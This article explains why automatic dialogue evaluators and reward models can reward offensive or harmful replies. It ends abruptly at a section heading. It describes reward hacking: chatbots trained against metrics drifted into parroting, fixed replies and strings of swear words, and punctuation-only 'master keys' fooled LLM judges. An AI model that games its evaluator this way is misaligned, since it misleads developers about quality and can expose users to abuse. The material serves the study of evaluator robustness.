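# Harmful and offensive replies that automatic dialogue evaluators reward, and how training data is curated to prevent it

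## How a dialogue evaluator works and why it can approve an offensive reply

A dialogue evaluator is a trained model that takes a conversation and a chatbot's candidate reply and scores the reply. Developers use these models because human ratings are slow and expensive. A team that changes its chatbot every week cannot ask people to reread thousands of conversations after each change. Researchers first used the scores to rank chatbots in papers. Now the scores often determine which reply a user sees, and many chatbots learn from them.

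Some evaluators give high scores to replies that insult the user, turn sexual without cause, or help someone do something dangerous. Researchers have documented this in small academic models and in commercial chatbots. One common remedy is data curation, which means removing, relabelling or adding examples in the evaluator's training data. Whether curation works depends on what caused the mistaken high score, and therefore on what the evaluator was trained on.

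Offensive replies are those that insult or demean, or that use profane or sexual language unsuited to the conversation. Harmful replies include all offensive replies, as well as those that give dangerous help or encourage users to hurt themselves or others.

### One function, three kinds of model

*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2022) defines the evaluator as a function, s = R(c, r), where c is the context (the conversation so far), r is the candidate reply and s is the score. Because the score is a single number, it has to reflect both the humour and the cruelty of a reply that is funny and cruel, which is why some later systems score safety separately.

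The oldest of the three kinds is the trained metric, which researchers build to stand in for human ratings when they compare chatbots. It replaced formulas such as BLEU, which came from machine translation and counted the words a reply shared with a "reference" reply written by a person. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of why counting words fails in conversation. One speaker suggests a film, the reference reply agrees enthusiastically, and the chatbot suggests doing something active instead. The chatbot's reply is sensible, but it scores very low because it shares no words with the reference. To train their own metric, ADEM, the researchers had crowdworkers rate 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from 1 to 5, then adjusted the model to minimize the squared difference between its scores and the human ones. ADEM still needed a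 reference reply as a third input, but later metrics did not, which makes the two-input formula above possible.

A reward model has the same inputs and output as a dialogue evaluator, but its score is used to train a chatbot or choose among its replies. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model. This layer converts the model's last internal state into one number for the whole reply.

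An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no special training. Someone gives it instructions, the conversation, and the reply (or two replies to compare), and asks for a verdict. The instructions define a good reply, as labels do for trained evaluators, so what they leave out affects the verdict as much as what they include.

All three differ from a safety classifier, which labels a reply safe or unsafe and does not measure its quality.

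### Where the labels come from

A trained metric or reward model needs examples with some indication of their quality. Direct ratings, such as ADEM's 1-to-5 scale, are the most obvious kind and among the most expensive to collect. Votes are far cheaper because forum readers and product users already vote on what they read. But they vote for their own reasons, and nobody has told them what the vote is supposed to measure.

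Reward models mostly learn from preference data: pairs of replies to one prompt, with a label saying which one a person or a model preferred. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred reply and y⁻ for the rejected one. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, then fits on one line:

loss = −log σ( R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that a person would pick the first reply. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to derive scores from comparisons. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss drops to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred replies and lowers those of rejected replies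 whatever they contain, so an insult in the y⁺ position is also pushed towards a higher score.

The training loss depends only on the gap between two replies' scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. Two rude replies can therefore make a valid training pair, and the milder one earns a higher score even if a decent person would have sent neither. A high score means that a reply is better than the alternatives in the data, and the loss sets no minimum score for an acceptable reply.

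The cheapest way to train an evaluator uses no human ratings. The developer takes real conversations, treats whatever a human said next as a good reply, and manufactures bad ones. *RUBER* (2017) drew a random reply from elsewhere in the training set and taught the model to score the real reply higher by at least a fixed margin. *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MAUDE, a metric trained on a wider range of bad replies, including real replies with the words shuffled, dropped or repeated, replies from other dialogues, and machine-generated replies to other contexts. Both methods assume that people say sensible things to one another. That holds well enough for small talk between paid volunteers but much less well for the open internet. *Just Say No* (2021) found that Reddit users' replies in offensive threads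 were highly offensive too.

### Why raters disagree about harm

Labels from people paid to judge harm directly are also imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels in general are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are. Annotators are influenced by their instructions, culture and time limits, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

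Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement about safety. Sometimes raters misunderstand the task. Many safety datasets show both the user's message and the chatbot's reply but ask for one label, so a rater may mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the request was vile. Sometimes the policy is vague. A rule against "offensive language", for example, does not specify whether raters should allow a slur quoted to explain it. And sometimes raters understand both the task and the rule but hold different values. Majority voting, the usual way to resolve disagreements, treats all three causes alike. Better training would reduce misunderstandings and clearer wording would reduce vagueness, but neither would remove differences in values.

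*ModelCitizens* (2025) measured that last kind of difference by comparing toxicity ratings from members of the group that a text targets with ratings from outsiders. The differences were statistically significant, but their direction varied by group. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, and content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Choosing more sensitive raters is therefore not a usable rule, because outsiders can err in either direction.

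Collecting a very large number of ratings helps, up to a point. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, from a deliberately varied pool of raters. As *SimBench* (2025) reproduces it, the overall question asked whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, unsafe advice, explicit material, stereotypes, slurs, false claims and conspiracy theories. That is broader than the definition of harmful content given above, since it includes misinformation. In one conversation, a user said that all was well, and the chatbot replied that the user had no obligation to keep talking to it. It is hard to say whether that reply is unsafe, cold or merely odd. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that sincere disagreement cannot yet be fully separated from careless rating.

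An evaluator gives each reply a single score, even when raters disagree. If six raters in ten prefer a risqué joke to a bland answer, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the joke scores about 0.4 points higher (the logarithm of 0.6/0.4). The other four raters' preferences narrow this gap, but best-of-n selection, described below, will still send the joke every time the choice is between those two.

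### Four uses of the score

The damage a flawed evaluator does depends on how developers use its scores. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) lists system development, monitoring and competitions among the uses for its LLM judge, and mentions training signals as a further possibility. Distinguishing four uses is enough to discuss offensive replies.

To compare chatbots, researchers run several on the same conversations and average the evaluator's scores for each. The scores do not affect the replies. If one reply in a hundred is offensive and gets a wrongly high score, the average barely changes, and the ranking probably stays the same. The error is hidden in the average but matters little for this purpose, although someone may pick the wrong chatbot when two have close scores.

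In best-of-n selection, which some researchers call sample-and-rerank, the chatbot generates n candidate replies to the user's message, the evaluator scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The outcome therefore depends on which kind of reply scores highest, not on the average score.

During training, the chatbot writes replies, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, this amounts to searching everything the chatbot could say for whatever the evaluator scores highest. The score can keep rising after it has stopped tracking what people wanted, a problem called over-optimisation. A kind of reply that the original chatbot produced once in a million attempts can become common.

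To filter data, developers score a large pool of conversations with an evaluator and train the next chatbot on those above a cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions this use for reward models that predict whether an answer is correct, but any evaluator can be used. The evaluator's mistakes then enter the dataset and may remain there after the evaluator is no longer in use.

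Each of these uses involves a harder search for high scores than the last, which puts more pressure on the evaluator. Comparing systems puts the least pressure on it and serving as a training reward puts the most, so a researcher who tests an evaluator on comparisons and then uses it as a reward has not tested it under the conditions it will face. The MAUDE paper, for example, validated its evaluator by correlation with human ratings and proposed in its conclusion that the evaluator could also help train chatbots.

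### Three routes to a high score

An evaluator can rank an offensive reply highest because the people who labeled its training data preferred replies like it. If forum voters upvote cruel jokes, or raters choose a reply that complies with a dangerous request over one that declines it, the evaluator learns that preference. It is accurate in the narrow sense that it will predict new labels from the same people well. Collecting more labels from the same source will not help, since they will reflect the same preference. Correcting the problem requires changing the labels, asking different people, or asking them a different question.

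Perhaps more often, the labels don't measure harm. ADEM's raters judged "overall quality". Hashemi and colleagues use nine questions, which cover qualities such as naturalness, relevance, citation quality and conciseness, and the summary question is only about whether the user would be satisfied. A widely copied instruction for LLM judges, reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not harm. A clear, correct and detailed answer to a question about making a weapon has most of those qualities.

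A rater asked only for "overall quality" will often mark down open abuse, but is less likely to mark down dangerous help, which tends to be well written. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) therefore includes a warning in its instructions for an LLM judge of harm that a fluent and courteous reply may still be maximally harmful. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses two separate judge prompts for the same reason. The first is for scoring helpfulness and honesty from 1 to 10. The second is for scoring harm, with 10 as the worst score, and covers whether the reply is offensive or discriminatory, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice carelessly. A reply could plausibly get a 9 on both scales, and a developer who ran only the first prompt would think it was excellent.

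An evaluator may also approve an offensive reply because its training data contained nothing like it. Training determines the evaluator's scores on the examples and, hopefully, on similar replies, but its scores on other replies are guesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that many different scoring functions fit the same comparisons equally well but can disagree wildly about replies outside the data. MAUDE, for example, was trained to give low scores to scrambled, repetitive and irrelevant replies, but its bad examples have no category for replies that are fluent, relevant and hateful. Its score for such a reply depends on what it happened to learn from other kinds of examples.

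An early study of a trained metric, *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019), found that ADEM gave most replies similar scores and failed on replies altered to confuse it. According to Deriu and colleagues, just deleting punctuation raised ADEM's score in 64% of cases. In their own experiments, a string of swear words outscored human replies.

An evaluator can approve an offensive reply for several reasons at once, and curation meant to address one can introduce another. Lowe and colleagues filtered human-written replies for potentially offensive language before sending them to the raters. This protected the raters, and it would also be a sound way to stop a chatbot from imitating insults. But it also removes examples that raters would have scored 1, so an evaluator trained on the ratings has less chance to learn that insults deserve that score.

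### Why a good correlation does not rule it out

Researchers usually vouch for a trained metric by reporting its Spearman correlation with human ratings. To compute it, they rank the replies from best to worst according to people, rank them again according to the evaluator, and compare each reply's two positions. With n replies, no ties, and d for the difference between a reply's two ranks, the formula is:

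ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are exactly reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Pearson correlation, which papers often report alongside it, measures how closely the scores themselves fit a straight line. The field counted modest values as success. ADEM reached a Spearman correlation of 0.43 on individual replies, against 0.05 for one version of BLEU. MAUDE averaged 0.24 over eight qualities, including fluency, engagingness and listening, none of which concerned offence. When Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each source of replies, ADEM's Pearson correlation with human scores rose to 0.954, but there were only four sources.

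Now take an imaginary evaluator with a far higher Spearman correlation than ADEM's or MAUDE's. People rank 1,000 replies, and 10 of them are offensive and come last, in places 991 to 1,000. The evaluator puts those 10 in places 1 to 10, and orders the other 990 exactly as people do. Each offensive reply has moved 990 places, which adds 10 × 990² = 9,801,000 to the sum of squares. Every other reply has slipped by 10 places, which adds 990 × 10² = 99,000. The total is 9,900,000, and the formula gives

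ρ = 1 − 59,400,000 / 999,999,000 ≈ 0.94.

On paper this is a superb metric. In use, it selects an offensive reply whenever one is on offer.

Testing the evaluator on pairs of replies, as developers commonly do with reward models, would not expose the problem either. The 1,000 replies form 499,500 pairs, and the evaluator gets only the 9,900 pairs of one offensive and one inoffensive reply wrong, so its accuracy is 98%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) makes a related criticism of this kind of test, which counts every wrong ordering as equally bad even though some do far more damage than others once training begins. The paper also tries versions that weight errors by their effect on training. These usually predict the trained chatbot's performance better, though sometimes still only weakly.

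How often a user receives an offensive reply depends on how many candidates the chatbot generates. Suppose that 2% of its candidates are offensive, independently of one another. If the evaluator's scores are unrelated to offensiveness, the user receives an offensive reply 2% of the time. If the evaluator always ranks offensive replies first, the user avoids one only when all n candidates are inoffensive. The chance of that is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of an offensive reply is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

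| Candidates per message (n) | Scores unrelated to offensiveness | Offensive replies ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% |

If 1 in 50 of a chatbot's candidate replies is offensive and the evaluator always prefers offensive replies, choosing from 20 candidates raises the rate of offensive replies to about 1 in 3, with no change to the chatbot itself. An evaluator that reliably ranked offensive replies last would make them extremely rare, because one would get through only if all 20 candidates were offensive. Developers generate more candidates to raise quality, but whether this makes offensive replies more or less common depends on how the evaluator ranks them.

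Real candidates are not independent, since a hostile message from the user makes all of them more likely to be offensive. The risk is therefore concentrated in conversations that were already going badly. The 2% figure is also an assumption, and a careful developer may start with a much lower one. But even with 1% of replies offensive and a correlation of 0.94, the hypothetical evaluator above would select an offensive reply about 18% of the time at n = 20. Someone would have to read its highest-ranked replies to discover this beforehand.

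## A string of swear words that outscored human replies

To find a metric's highest-scoring replies without reading thousands of candidates, Deriu and colleagues trained a chatbot to maximize the metric's score and then read what it wrote. For one metric, the chatbot learned to answer conversations with a jumble of exclamation marks, digits, asterisks and one swear word repeated many times. On average, this jumble scored more than 300 times as high as human replies from the same dataset.

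### From ADEM to metrics without human ratings

The metrics in this 2022 experiment were successors to ADEM, the 2017 metric that learned from crowdworkers' ratings. ADEM converted the conversation, the candidate reply and the human reference reply into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If c, r and g are those three vectors, its formula was

score = (cᵀMr + gᵀNr − α) / β

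Training adjusted the matrices M and N to bring the scores close to the human ratings, while the constants α and β put the initial scores between 1 and 5. A reply scored well if its vector, once transformed by these matrices, resembled the vectors of the conversation and the reference. Lowe and colleagues already knew that such a model could learn shortcuts. Because raters tend to prefer shorter replies, the team rebalanced the training examples to stop ADEM from using length to predict the rating. A version without the reference reply had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.37, a fairly small drop from the full model's 0.43.

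Deriu and colleagues tested four metrics that need neither a reference nor human ratings to learn from:

- USR produces three scores. USR Ret estimates how well a reply fits the conversation, USR MLM estimates how predictable its words are, and USR Full combines the two.
- MAUDE learned to tell real replies from scrambled, mismatched and machine-generated ones.
- BlenderLM uses the language model inside Blenderbot, a chatbot from Facebook, to score how likely a reply is.
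- ATT, short for Adversarial Turing Test, estimates whether a human or a machine wrote the reply. It comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*.

None of the four learned from labels that said whether a reply was offensive.

### Training a chatbot to find the flaw

Training a chatbot to raise its score on a sound metric should make the chatbot better, but if the metric rewards some bad replies, the chatbot will probably learn to produce them. Deriu and colleagues used Blenderbot, then a state-of-the-art chatbot, as the policy (the model that acts and learns in reinforcement learning) and the metric's score as the reward.

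They trained Blenderbot with an actor-critic algorithm. Blenderbot read a conversation c and wrote a reply r, and the metric scored it. A second model, the critic, estimated what score to expect. The advantage, A, is roughly how far the actual score exceeded that expectation. The algorithm then changed Blenderbot's parameters, θ, in the direction

A(c, r) × ∇ log π(r | c)

where π(r | c) is the probability that Blenderbot gives reply r in conversation c, and ∇ is the direction in which changing θ raises that probability fastest. A reply that beats expectations becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. No person rates anything during this process. The update rule also has no term that keeps the chatbot close to normal conversation, so only the metric's score matters.

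Deriu and colleagues ran the experiment on three collections of conversations: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues and PersonaChat, in which strangers chat in assigned characters. They trained on one part of each collection and measured the average reward on another. Counting USR as three scores, there were 18 pairs of score and dataset. They trained ten times for each pair, with each run lasting 7,500 updates (15 epochs of 500), and kept the run with the highest reward. Choosing the highest-reward run is a sensible way to look for a metric's worst failure, but it does not show how often ordinary training would produce the same failure.

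### Parrots, fixed replies and patterns

Blenderbot settled on one of three degenerate strategies in each of the 18 pairs. In 13, it gave the same reply whatever the other person had said. In three, it parroted parts of the conversation, sometimes with small changes such as "I" for "you". In the remaining two, it inserted words from the conversation into a fixed template.

These are the results for PersonaChat. The scores use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

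| Score | Human replies | Trained chatbot | What the chatbot wrote | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.927 | 0.977 | A remark about loving music | 0.605 |
| USR MLM | 0.267 | 0.852 | A claim to be a stay-at-home mother | 0.303 |
| USR Full | 7.512 | 7.542 | Parts of the conversation | 0.585 |
| MAUDE | 0.951 | 0.933 | Questions about work and free time | 0.357 |
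| BlenderLM | 0.153 | 0.250 | A pleasantry and a question about hobbies | 0.266 |
| ATT | 0.0024 | 0.813 | Mostly one swear word | −0.099 |

Only MAUDE scored human replies above the trained chatbot's, and even MAUDE failed on the other two datasets. In DailyDialog, a fixed reply that asked what kind of car the other person had bought scored 0.985, while human replies scored 0.898. USR Full did better than most, scoring human replies higher on two datasets and only 0.03 lower on PersonaChat. USR Ret correlated best with human ratings on PersonaChat, yet it gave a near-perfect score to the same remark about music in every conversation.

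The training record shows over-optimisation. In one run that Deriu and colleagues plot, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92, which on its own would have suggested that the chatbot was improving. Over the same run, the share of conversations that received an identical reply rose from 0 to 94%.

### Why ATT may have rewarded swearing

ATT produced the most extreme result even though Gao and colleagues designed it to withstand this sort of attack. They paired each human reply in a set of Reddit conversations with a machine-generated one and trained ATT to score the human reply higher. They used the same loss as for a reward model trained on preference data, with the human reply always treated as the preferred one, so even an insult was preferred if a Reddit user had written it. Gao and colleagues warn that their data may contain offensive or toxic language, and they treat what makes human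 writing good as outside the scope of their work.

ATT then went through rounds of attack and defence. In each attack, reinforcement learning trained a chatbot to write replies that ATT would classify as human. In each defence, ATT trained on the fakes from that round and all earlier ones. The chatbot was reset to its original state before every attack, because early attackers tended to find ungrammatical text that ATT accepted as human and were then hard to steer towards fluent writing. One early fake answered a question about why anything exists with mock-biblical nonsense. After about 30 rounds, ATT's accuracy stayed above 75%. It identified the human reply in 85% of pairs against the most successful attacker, while a version trained without these rounds managed 52%, close to chance.

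The attack rounds helped ATT, which was the only metric in the 2022 experiment to give low scores to replies copied from the conversation. But this kind of defence covers only what the attackers wrote. Gao and colleagues explain that the early nonsense worked because ATT had not yet seen anything like it, and the swearing probably worked for the same reason. Deriu and colleagues used a different chatbot in a different kind of conversation, and it could produce text that ATT's attackers never wrote.

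Another possible explanation is that the model, trained to tell human replies from machine replies, learned to treat swearing as a sign of a human writer. People swear on Reddit, while the machine replies that Gao and colleagues print as examples are bland, such as a polite admission of not knowing. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, the failure would come partly from the labels, not only from a gap in the training data, and adding more Reddit conversations would not help.

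ATT also seems to have been a poor metric for PersonaChat even without an attack, since its correlation with human ratings there was slightly negative. On DailyDialog, where the correlation was 0.154, the winning reply contained milder expletives and scored 0.435, against 0.0006 for human replies. On Empathetic Dialogues, where the correlation was highest (0.385), the winning reply was a garbled statement about feeling ashamed, with no swearing, and it scored 0.731 against 0.120 for human replies. The profanity was worst where the correlation was lowest, though three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

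The experiment shows that a published metric could rank profanity far above human conversation, but it doesn't estimate how common the problem was. Every other metric led the chatbot to polite text. The "fixed" reply on PersonaChat was actually a set of replies that used the same few words and symbols in varying order and quantity. They were gibberish that any reader would notice and a simple filter for repeated words would block. A fluent insult would be harder to catch, but neither Deriu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues measured how often ordinary offensive replies receive high scores.

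### Offensive replies that look normal

A working chatbot's offensive replies can be much less obvious. Nyberg, Manuvinakurike and Paetzel-Prüsmann (2021), in *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation*, built dialogue for a robot that plays a geography guessing game with a person and can be encouraging, indifferent, or impatient and provocative. They trained six versions of a language model on 1,512 lines written by crowdworkers, then had other crowdworkers rate 540 generated lines on qualities including offensiveness, which was scored from 1 to 5.

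Raters found the lines from all six versions more offensive than those written by crowdworkers. The least offensive pair of models averaged about 2.4 and 2.5, compared with 1.9 for the human lines. But the researchers read through the output and found no slurs. The worst-rated line told the player that this game would be their last for a very long time, which could pass for a death threat. Others called the player lazy or bad at the game. The training data included lines that had been rejected as offensive, which the researchers kept because they were still relevant to the game.

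Nyberg and colleagues also compared the human ratings with an automatic score, which rose slightly with how typical a line seemed (a correlation of 0.137) and how far it moved the conversation forward (0.106). They found no correlation with offensiveness. The study was large enough to detect the two weak correlations, so a strong relationship with offensiveness is unlikely. They attribute this to the score measuring similarity of content, while a change as small as an added exclamation mark can make a line much ruder.

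This automatic score was BLEU, the word-counting formula that trained metrics were supposed to replace, so the result is not direct evidence about USR, MAUDE or ATT. Still, a developer who relied on BLEU, a standard score at the time, to choose between versions of this robot would have learned nothing about which one was rude to players.

### A reward model with its sign reversed

A chatbot can also learn to write offensive text from a reward model that scores such text correctly. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accidental case. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. Human labelers chose the best of four continuations, and 5,000 of these comparisons were enough to train the model. The researchers told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the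 reward model learned to give them low scores.

A change to the code then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the labelers would have liked least. According to OpenAI, this would usually have produced incoherent text, because a chatbot trained to maximize a strange score tends to drift away from natural language. Developers limit the drift with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the chatbot's word choices become less like those of the original model. The bug reversed the sign of this penalty too, and the resulting model was optimized for negative sentiment but still wrote natural language. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets a worker stop the production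 line.

In the 2022 experiment, ATT wrongly gave profanity high scores, and the chatbot found gibberish that exploited the error. In the 2019 accident, OpenAI's reward model correctly gave sexual text low scores, but a programming error made training reward it. The accident also shows that a KL penalty can stop a chatbot from collapsing into repeated swear words, but doesn't keep its fluent text decent if the score rewards indecent text.

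The same project had a less dramatic problem with summaries. Labelers were supposed to penalize inaccuracy, but their instructions did not mention copying, and they could work fastest by choosing whichever summary copied from the source. After the model was trained on 60,000 comparisons, only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new. This resembles the parrot strategy, except that here people had preferred the copied text. A chatbot can learn the same behaviour from a metric that misses a fault or from raters who take shortcuts, and a developer cannot tell which one to fix from the chatbot's replies alone.

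### What more recent searches found

Gao and colleagues built ATT on GPT-2. Modern reward models start from much more capable language models and learn from preference data that often includes judgements about harm. Researchers have continued to search these newer models for strange text that gets high scores.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open-source reward models that ranked well on a public leaderboard. They had each model score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" instead of training a chatbot to find high-scoring replies. A token is a word or fragment of a word that a language model handles as a unit, and there were about 128,000 to score for some models and 256,000 for others. Because the replies were so short, it was possible to score them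 all, so the search could not miss a high-scoring swear word.

Neither of the two rankings that the paper discusses in detail had a swear word at the top. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and the other to words such as "freedom" and "opportunity". The first model's highest scores were around 4.6, and its average was about −5.3. The swear word that ATT had rated highly, here in capital letters, scored −9.3 and ranked near the bottom with slurs and words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues attribute these low scores to training for harmlessness. The other model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

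They also used an optimization algorithm to search for longer replies that the first model scored highly. The replies it found were often still ungrammatical nonsense, but they were sugary and harmless instead of profane. For a question about the best thing ever, the top result was a broken string of phrases about authentic love that ended by addressing the reader as a friend.

In the rankings, both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, including "blacks" in one and "homosexuals" in the other. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear unusually often in rejected training examples, and that the models therefore learned to penalize mentions of a group as well as abuse of it. An evaluator that has learned to avoid offensive words can be unfair to the people those words target.

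Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings with human opinion. On a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, "The Holocaust" came last, yet most of the models placed it substantially higher. The models generally agreed with people less about the worst items than about the best. Christian and colleagues point out that raters usually choose the better of two replies rather than the worse, which may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad replies. The search is also limited because the score a model gives a one-word answer to a cheerful question reveals little about how it would score a cruel joke after a hostile message.

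LLM judges have a similar problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested whether judges asked to check answers to questions would accept replies with no real content, which it calls "master keys". OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o accepted replies made only of punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time. Harmless words in other languages also fooled judges frequently. Judges the researchers trained to resist the trick accepted almost none of these replies.

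This result shows that a far more capable evaluator could still reward text that any person would reject at a glance. It is not evidence that GPT-4o would reward abusive replies, because these master keys had no substance but were not offensive.

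## Evaluators trained on Reddit votes

ATT, the metric that rewarded a string of swear words, was trained on Reddit to recognize replies written by a person. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, released in 2020, was trained to predict which of those human-written replies other people liked. Reddit is a forum divided into communities called subreddits, whose users vote comments up or down. A comment's score, known as karma, is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit users have cast far more of these votes than any team could afford to commission.

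### From votes to training pairs

Raw scores are hard to compare because a dull comment in a busy thread can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet thread, and early comments have longer to collect them than late ones. The DialogRPT team therefore compared only replies to the same context and discarded any pair posted more than an hour apart. That left 133 million pairs, compared with the 5,000 used in OpenAI's 2019 experiment with book passages. The pairs had the same form as preference data, and the reply with more votes or follow-up comments counted as preferred.

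DialogRPT is a set of five models that start from DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. Three of them predict feedback and two predict whether a reply is a genuine human one.

| Model | What a high score predicts | Result on Reddit test data |
|---|---|---|
| updown | More upvotes than another reply | 68.3% of pairs correct |
| width | More direct replies | 75.2% of pairs correct |
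| depth | A longer follow-up thread | 69.5% of pairs correct |
| human_vs_rand | The reply belongs to this conversation | 88.6% of real replies in the top places |
| human_vs_machine | A person wrote the reply | About 98% correct |

Upvotes are only moderately predictable from the text, since guessing would get half the pairs right. The upvote test was also easier than the training task because it included only pairs whose scores differed by at least 20, while training had no minimum difference. In training, a reply with three votes could be "preferred" over one with two, although one reader could have reversed that order.

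Developers can use DialogRPT for best-of-n selection. In an example from Microsoft Research, someone asks whether we can restart 2020, and DialoGPT generates a list of candidate replies. The most probable is a plain yes, but DialogRPT's upvote model scores it only 0.302. A less probable reply about going back to the beginning and starting there scores highest, at 0.431. Reranking thus moves the chatbot from its most probable replies towards ones that Reddit users might upvote, as the developers intended. It could also favour a joke at someone's expense if Reddit users tend to upvote such jokes.

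The team also combined the feedback models with a model of human-likeness and asked crowdworkers to judge the result. The combined ranking matched people's preferences better than the baselines did. One baseline was perplexity, a measure of how predictable a reply is to a language model, which had predicted upvotes slightly worse than chance.

The published training instructions limit length and posting time but include no step for removing offensive text. The model card for Microsoft Research's upvote model, *DialogRPT-updown*, doesn't warn about offensive replies either. DialogRPT started from the parameters of DialoGPT, whose developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. But this filtering affected only what the ranker had learned before it was trained on votes, and it learned which replies to prefer from the votes.

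### DialogRPT in the Alexa Prize

University teams soon tried DialogRPT in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for chatbots that hold spoken conversations with the public. *Alquist 4.0* (2021) describes a chatbot that relied mostly on dialogues written by hand. When a user said something the writers had not planned for, the chatbot used DialogRPT to choose among candidate replies from a modified DialoGPT.

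In *Proto*, Saha, Das and colleagues (2021) used DialogRPT's human-likeness scoring with a second ranker but left out the vote models. They found that neural generators often produced nonsensical, false or otherwise undesirable replies that the rankers failed to penalize, so they added checks after ranking. A separate classifier detected foul or sensitive messages from users, and the chatbot answered these with a prepared reply and a change of subject, so ranking had less influence in the conversations where an offensive reply was most likely.

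Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, tested how well DialogRPT worked outside Reddit. They logged the candidate replies of their Alexa Prize chatbot, Athena, and had lab members mark the ones they would say next. DialogRPT's depth model was the best ready-made ranker, putting a marked reply first 50.56% of the time. A ranker trained on about 2,000 labelled sets of candidates from Athena's conversations did so 70.79% of the time, so a small number of labels from the right conversations was more useful than millions of Reddit votes. However, the labels recorded which reply fitted the conversation, and many of Athena's candidates came from scripts and databases, so the test doesn't show how DialogRPT would rank an insult.

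### Who replies to an offensive comment

People who vote and reply in a Reddit thread chose to take part in it, and they may not resemble the people who will use a chatbot. *Just Say No* studied this in offensive conversations. Its published dataset, ToxiChat, contains 2,000 Reddit threads written between May and October 2019, with added replies from DialoGPT and from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Half the threads were drawn at random, and the other half were chosen because a classifier had judged the last comment offensive.

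Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked whether each comment was rude or disrespectful towards a person or group, and whether it agreed with the comments before it. Human replies agreed with 41.62% of offensive comments and 12.89% of safe ones. By the crowdworkers' labels, 90.7% of the replies that agreed with an offensive comment were themselves offensive.

The crowdworkers often disagreed about whether one comment supported another. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was only 0.22. The researchers counted a reply as agreeing if two of the five raters said so. They then ran classifiers over 5 million more threads and again found that users agreed about three times as often with offensive comments as with other comments. The classifiers were trained on the same crowdworkers' labels, so this result confirms that the pattern is widespread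 without confirming that the labels are right.

*Just Say No* suggests that people who dislike an offensive comment mostly ignore it, while those who share its view reply. If so, the replies come from a sympathetic minority. DialogRPT compares two replies to the same comment, which corrects for the thread's popularity but not for the missing reactions of people who ignored the comment. An evaluator trained to prefer human replies would also learn from the sympathetic minority, and one trained to predict long threads might learn to reward provocative replies.

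The study did not measure votes, which may be less skewed than replies. Downvoting is quick and doesn't draw a user into an argument, so people who would never answer an insult may still downvote it. But a community that gathers to mock some group will presumably upvote the mockery. Which effect is stronger probably varies between subreddits, and the evaluator learns from all of them together.

An evaluator can also miss agreement that is offensive only in context. "I know, right?" is harmless after a complaint about the weather but offensive after a slur. DialogRPT's training instructions limit each example to 50 tokens and cut longer examples from the beginning. In a long exchange, the ranker's input may therefore omit the remark that the reply agrees with.

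### How often chatbots joined in

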